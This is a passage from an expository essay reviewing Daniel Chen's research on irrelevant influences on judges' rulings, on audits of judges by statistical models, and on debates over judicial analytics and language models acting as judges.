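Chen and Loecher presented the temperature study as a replication of their own weather results, so its failure weakens the support for those results. It doesn't directly refute them, because Chen and Loecher measured the weather differently. In their data, judges' grant rates were 1.0 percentage points lower on snowy days and 2.3 points lower on days with high winds, but rain made no clear difference. They also suggest that both very hot and very cold days make judges harsher, a pattern that Spamann's straight-line estimate could miss. But when Spamann tested several weather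 measures together in a much longer run of asylum cases, he found little sign of any effect. Weather is therefore one of the weaker entries on Chen's list.

A similar problem arose with the claim that federal judges gave longer sentences on "sleepy Mondays", the days after clocks go forward. Spamann (2017), in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, showed that the result depended on how the original researchers transformed the data and which cases they left out. With better methods, he found no significant effect.

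Selective reporting is a particular danger in this field because researchers can try so many irrelevant features. If they tested 20 that had no effect, they should expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The football result is more open to this doubt than the sequence effect, which has a larger sample, a clearer theory and parallel results in two other settings. Both could be tested on new rulings, because Chen's football and sequence studies only cover rulings up to 2013. The immigration courts have published their case data since 2018 and update them monthly.

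None of these disputes affects the evidence that judges differ from one another. Spamann, who is sceptical of the weather effect, notes that the middle half of immigration judges still spans more than 20 percentage points after adjusting for the recorded features of their cases. That range is about 14 times the average football effect.

### Judges and defendants from the same group

*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Chen co-wrote, tested whether defendants did better when their judge shared their gender or religion, and found almost no such bias. It examined more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018, using a neural network to infer gender and religion from names. Courts assigned cases to judges nearly at random, so similar defendants faced judges from their own group and from other groups.

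Overall, sharing the judge's gender or religion made almost no difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large average effect. Judges did somewhat favour defendants who shared their surname, which can indicate a shared caste, but only when the name was rare. The 2023 working paper by Ash and colleagues also reported a small religious bias during Ramadan, which the published abstract does not mention.

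This test can't detect a prejudice that all judges share. If Hindu and Muslim judges were equally harsh towards Muslim defendants, those defendants would gain nothing from having a Muslim judge, and the estimate would be zero.

The result may also be specific to India. *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender* (Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2021) found that judges in Kenya favoured defendants of their own gender and of their own ethnic group.

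## Should such models audit judges or replace them?

Chen wants models to audit judges' decisions without deciding any cases. He argues against replacing judges with models of past rulings, because a model that accurately predicts a large body of past cases will have learned the judges' biases too.

A single landmark case can also overturn decades of decisions. A model trained on those decisions would keep predicting the old result until enough new rulings had accumulated, and it would still score well on older cases.

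### Deleting the irrelevant features

An obvious remedy is to leave the irrelevant features, W, out of the model. This works fairly well for the weather, because little in an applicant's file reveals whether it snowed on the day of the hearing. A model without weather data therefore averages over good and bad days.

Race and nationality are harder to remove because other features correlate with them. Suppose a court hears equal numbers of applicants from two groups with equally strong claims, and grants 50% of group A's claims but only 30% of group B's. Nine in ten members of group B speak a certain language, compared with one in ten members of group A. A researcher deletes the group from the data but keeps the language. A model trained on this data predicts a 32% success rate for speakers of that language and 48% for everyone else, so its predictions average 46.4% for group A and 33.6% for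 group B. The predicted gap is 12.8 percentage points, nearly two thirds of the original 20.

Deleting the language as well would close the gap, but an applicant's language may be evidence of where they come from and what danger they face there. The model would also predict 40% for everyone, so if 50% was the right rate, it would spread the unfair treatment of group B across both groups.

It would be better to keep the group in the training data, so that the model attributes the gap to the group rather than the language, and then to predict every case as if the applicant belonged to group A. That gives everyone 50%. But someone has to decide that the court treated group A correctly, and the method can correct only for influences that the data record. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson likewise considers it superficial at best, and possibly counterproductive, to exclude inputs that correlate with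 race from algorithms that estimate the risk of future crime.

### How an audit could help judges

In the parabola model, a mood shifts a sentence by b/(2k), where b is the strength of the mood's influence and k is how much the judge cares about being right. A remedy can therefore reduce the shift by weakening that influence or by making the judge care more about being right.

Chen's training proposal aims mainly at auditing judges. He would teach them how relevant and irrelevant factors affect rulings, along with some data analysis. In The Verge's *How artificial intelligence can help us make judges less biased* (2019), he says he would rather give judges a theory that explains many biases than a long list of biases that is hard to remember.

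He also proposes feedback for individual judges. A court could show judges the patterns in their own rulings and writings, or tell them what a model predicts for the case in front of them. If a judge's record suggests a lean, a nudge might prompt the judge to spend a few more hours or days on the case. In a passage of the essay quoted in The Humanist, Chen suggests that "simply alerting judges" to suspiciously predictable behaviour may be enough to change it.

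Another idea is to show judges what their rulings do to people. Because the Circuit Courts draw their panels by lottery, a circuit will sometimes get more judges of a certain leaning than expected. Researchers can predict rulings from these chance differences and compare what happens afterwards. With this method, Chen estimates that a pro-choice abortion ruling made states 18% less likely to have each of several abortion restrictions. He suggests that knowing such effects may make judges less indifferent, which in the parabola model means raising k. For the less careful judge in the burglary example, doubling k would cut the bad-mood sentence from 28 months to 26.

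In the April 2018 draft, Chen also suggests comparing a judge with a model of that judge. If the judge does better than the model, the judge is probably noticing important facts missing from the data. If the judge does worse, irrelevant influences are a more likely explanation. This comparison requires a way to tell who did better. In bail cases, a researcher can count later arrests, provided that the judge and the model release the same number of people. The test is much harder to apply in asylum cases, because the courts rarely learn what happened to the people they sent home.

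### The New Orleans prosecutors

One study in the essay's bibliography, *Algorithms as Prosecutors* (Amaranto, Ash, Chen and colleagues, 2017), does compare the results of human decisions with those of a model's. It uses records from the Orleans Parish District Attorney's office for 1988 to 1999, covering about 430,000 charges and 145,000 defendants. After an arrest, a prosecutor called a screener decides whether to pursue or drop the charges. The researchers trained a model on people whose charges the screeners had dropped, to predict whether police would arrest them again within five years.

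The model was right about 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple model using only age and the severity of the charge, and 52% for always guessing "rearrested".

Screeners don't record how risky they think each person is, but comparing strict and lenient screeners can suggest whether they release the safest people first. Suppose two screeners each see 100 similar arrestees. The strict one charges 60 and releases 40, while the lenient one charges 40 and releases 60. If both released the safest people first, the lenient screener would release roughly the same kinds of people as the strict one, plus 20 riskier ones. The people strict screeners release should therefore have a lower predicted risk on average. Chen reports that the pattern in New Orleans looked closer to what random release would produce.

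Amaranto and colleagues then tested whether the model could choose better. In the example, it would pick the 20 riskiest people among the lenient screener's 60 releases and charge them too. Both screeners would then have released 40 people, and the researchers could compare the two groups' rearrest rates. In the real data, the model's choices reduced rearrest rates by 5% to 9%, depending on how strict the screeners were. Picking the extra people at random in 1,000 trials didn't match that reduction.

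Nobody knows what the people whom screeners charged would have done if released. Copus, Hübert and Laqueur call this problem "selective labels" in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Credibility Revolution in Empirical Legal Studies*, another chapter of *Law as Data*. Amaranto and colleagues avoid it because their model only adds charges against people whose later record they can see.

The result is provisional, though. The researchers reported it on the same data they had used to tune the model, and had not yet tried the model on the cases they had set aside for a final test. The result also depends on strict and lenient screeners having received similar cases. Chen writes that the office assigned cases at random or in rotation, but the researchers found that rearrest rates oddly rose and then fell as strictness increased, and suggested that some screeners may have specialised in certain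 crimes. The model's second most important input was apparently how long the prosecutor had been a lawyer, which could help predict an arrestee's future only if different prosecutors saw or released different kinds of people.

A rearrest also may not mean that the screener made a mistake. The screener may have dropped the charge because there was too little evidence to win at trial, which is a proper reason to drop it. Amaranto and colleagues reply that prosecutors surely care about rearrests anyway, but a high risk of some future arrest is not a proper reason to bring a charge. Race, sex and age were also among the inputs whose removal hurt the model most, so its accuracy depended partly on features that Chen would put in W.

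The study's racial results are too inconsistent to rely on. The researchers write that the model tended to rate Black defendants as riskier, but also report that it predicted rearrest for 88% of the white defendants whom screeners released and only 38% of the Black ones. The actual rearrest rates they give, 75% for white defendants and 42% for Black defendants, can't produce the overall figure of 52% when 86% of defendants are Black and 11% are white. The researchers propose the model as an aid to screeners, not a replacement.

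### Does feedback change decisions?

The essay's evidence that feedback works comes from professional basketball. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) followed up an earlier finding that, from 1991 to 2002, NBA players received about 4% more fouls from refereeing crews entirely of the other race than from crews entirely of their own. The gap was still there in the 2003 to 2006 seasons. In May 2007 the finding made the front page of the New York Times and drew comments from star players, and over the next four seasons the estimated gap was almost exactly zero.

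Pope and colleagues concluded that the referees had most likely corrected themselves, after finding little support for other explanations. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, and the newcomers were no less biased. The share of mixed-race crews had not risen since the publicity. League officials said they had neither discussed the study with the referees nor changed their training or incentives.

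The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gap fell by 0.23 fouls per 48 minutes, with a standard error of 0.13, so the drop is significant only at the 10% level. There was also no comparison group of referees who missed the news. The referees faced public exposure, whereas Chen mostly proposes private feedback, and Pope and colleagues leave open whether private feedback would work. A referee can also probably watch for one famous bias more easily than a judge can watch for a dozen small ones.

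Chen has evidence that training changes how judges rule, though not that it makes them fairer. By 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended an economics course, which began as a two-week programme in 1976. He reports that judges shifted their votes by 10% in economics cases. When judges gained more discretion over sentencing, those with economics training gave sentences 20% longer than their colleagues', and they made racial and gender disparities worse. If judges chose whether to attend, part of the difference may reflect who signed up. At the end of the April 2018 draft, Chen asks whether seeing the findings about bias would make judges less biased, but he doesn't answer.

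Judges also respond to advice from algorithms, sometimes in unwelcome ways. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail by 50%, apart from any effect of the risk predictions themselves. Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

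An alert that shows a judge a predicted sentence just before a ruling might anchor the judge's decision, and anchoring is one of the reasoning errors Chen lists. Feedback about past rulings seems safer because it doesn't push the judge towards a particular result in a pending case.

### Reasons and consistency

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object to treating judges as black boxes that turn inputs into outputs. They fear that prediction will displace persuasion. One of their examples is a model of the European Court of Human Rights that used the 2,000 most common short word sequences in the court's judgments, ignoring their meaning. Such a model can confuse two cases that use similar words but have opposite results, and a litigant can't argue with it.

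Pasquale and Cashwell argue that judges have to explain important decisions, and that people can question them and rebuke them for discrimination. They are answering the common objection that nobody knows what goes on in a judge's head either. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a judge influenced by a football result is unlikely to cite it. But even an insincere reason is useful, because an appeal court can examine it and later litigants can hold the judge to it.

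Hildebrandt (2017), in *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, allows that machine learning may predict the content of the law far better than earlier, logic-based systems. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, draws on Hildebrandt's work to argue that a successful prediction is still not a legal judgment. People can plan their lives around the law because they share an understanding of what its words do and who may speak for it. McBride argues that if courts treated statistical output as a ruling, they would weaken the connection between that shared understanding and people's ability to plan.

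These objections count heavily against replacing judges and much less against auditing them, since an audited judge still has to write a reasoned decision. But an alert also needs an explanation. A judge told only that a ruling looks unusual can't tell whether the cause was a bad mood or a medical report that the model never saw. It would be more useful to tell the judge, for example, that their grant rate tends to fall after two grants in a row.

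An audit can also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors* notes that judges have good reasons to look at what their colleagues decide, but that the majority isn't always correct. Suppose two judges each hear 100 asylum claims, 80 of which deserve to be granted. One grants all 80 and the other grants only 20 of them. After seeing each other's figures, both grant 50. The harsh judge then wrongly denies 30 people instead of 60, but the other wrongly denies 30 instead of none. Their decisions are more consistent, but together they still wrongly deny 60 people.

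### Public scores in Australia and France

If researchers publish their audits, other people can use them too. Cesta (2024), in *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics*, describes the case of Judge Street of Australia's Federal Circuit Court. After the judge rejected an application to review a migration decision in 2015, the applicant appealed, alleging bias and submitting a sworn statement that the judge had rejected 252 of 254 such applications. The appeal failed. Four years later, researchers at Macquarie University counted 830 rejections in 844 applications and reported that higher courts had overturned 91 of the judge's verdicts. The Federal Circuit Court then announced that Judge Street was receiving mentoring.

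The rejection rate alone doesn't show how many applications deserved to succeed. The 91 reversals are better evidence because other judges examined those rulings and found legal errors. The episode also suggests that published statistics can prompt a court to act where a single appeal did not.

Cesta also warns that incomplete data or programming errors can mislead the public about judges, and that few people can check the calculations. Judges may also change their behaviour to improve their scores, which would threaten their independence. Copus and colleagues mention a related problem, Campbell's law, which holds that people tend to distort a measure once others use it to judge them. For instance, if a court took short proceedings as a sign of snap judgments, a judge could schedule more hearings without listening more carefully.

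France responded to such concerns in 2019 by making it a crime to analyse judges by reusing data on their identities. Parliament worried about pressure on judges and about litigants gaming the system. The ban presumably wouldn't affect research like Chen's study of birthdays in French courts, which doesn't depend on who the judge was. But a French version of the asylum research, which compares individual judges, would probably be illegal, so the ban hides real disparities as well as protecting judges from misleading rankings.

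When Cesta reviewed the field in 2024, other governments had not followed France, and Australia had shown no sign of regulating judicial analytics. He found so little research on how it affects people that it was hard to say whether any particular rule was justified.

### Language models as judges

Chen's argument about accuracy applies to models trained to reproduce past rulings. A large language model is trained on a vast range of text, then trained further to follow instructions. A court could ask it to apply a statute to the facts rather than predict what a judge would do, so its success needn't depend on copying judges' biases.

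Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested such a system in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the case made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. Sympathy swayed the judges but precedent did not, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it to decide more like the judges.

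If sympathy is an irrelevant feature, GPT-4o came closer than the judges to Chen's idea of justice. This was only one case and one model, and stronger models have since appeared, but it shows that a machine judge need not share the weaknesses of human judges. Whether sympathy is irrelevant is a harder question. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI to change the values by which people judge courts, especially in areas such as criminal justice where discretionary moral judgment matters most.

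Language models could still pick up bias from their training text. Chen reports that judges' writings help predict how harshly they sentence, reducing the error by about 24% compared with always guessing the average, so a model trained on those writings might absorb the same attitudes. Researchers can test for this by giving the model the same file twice and changing only the applicant's name or nationality. They can't test a human judge this way because the judge would remember the first hearing.

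Scholars also disagree over whether a machine's reasons would count as reasons. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should in principle accept an AI judge if its opinions are persuasive enough to beat human judges' opinions in a fair contest. McBride replies to such arguments that text resembling legal reasoning doesn't prove that any reasoning took place. Some of McBride's evidence, such as poor performance on analogies, concerns models from 2023 or earlier and is now out of date. However good a machine's opinions become, they don't settle who has the authority to decide a case.

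The public seems to want a person in charge. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Benjamin Chen (not Daniel), Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought machine decisions less fair than human ones, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Human review can still be unfair even if it looks fair. In Kentucky, judges had the final say and used it less generously for Black defendants. Daniel Chen now also favours collaboration between judges and AI, the subject of his book project *Machine Justice*, according to *Daniel Chen*, a profile by CASBS, the Stanford research centre where he has a fellowship.

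Chen's audits depend on comparing randomly assigned judges, which would also become impossible if a single model replaced them all. The model could be too harsh on everyone, and researchers would have no disparity between judges to find.
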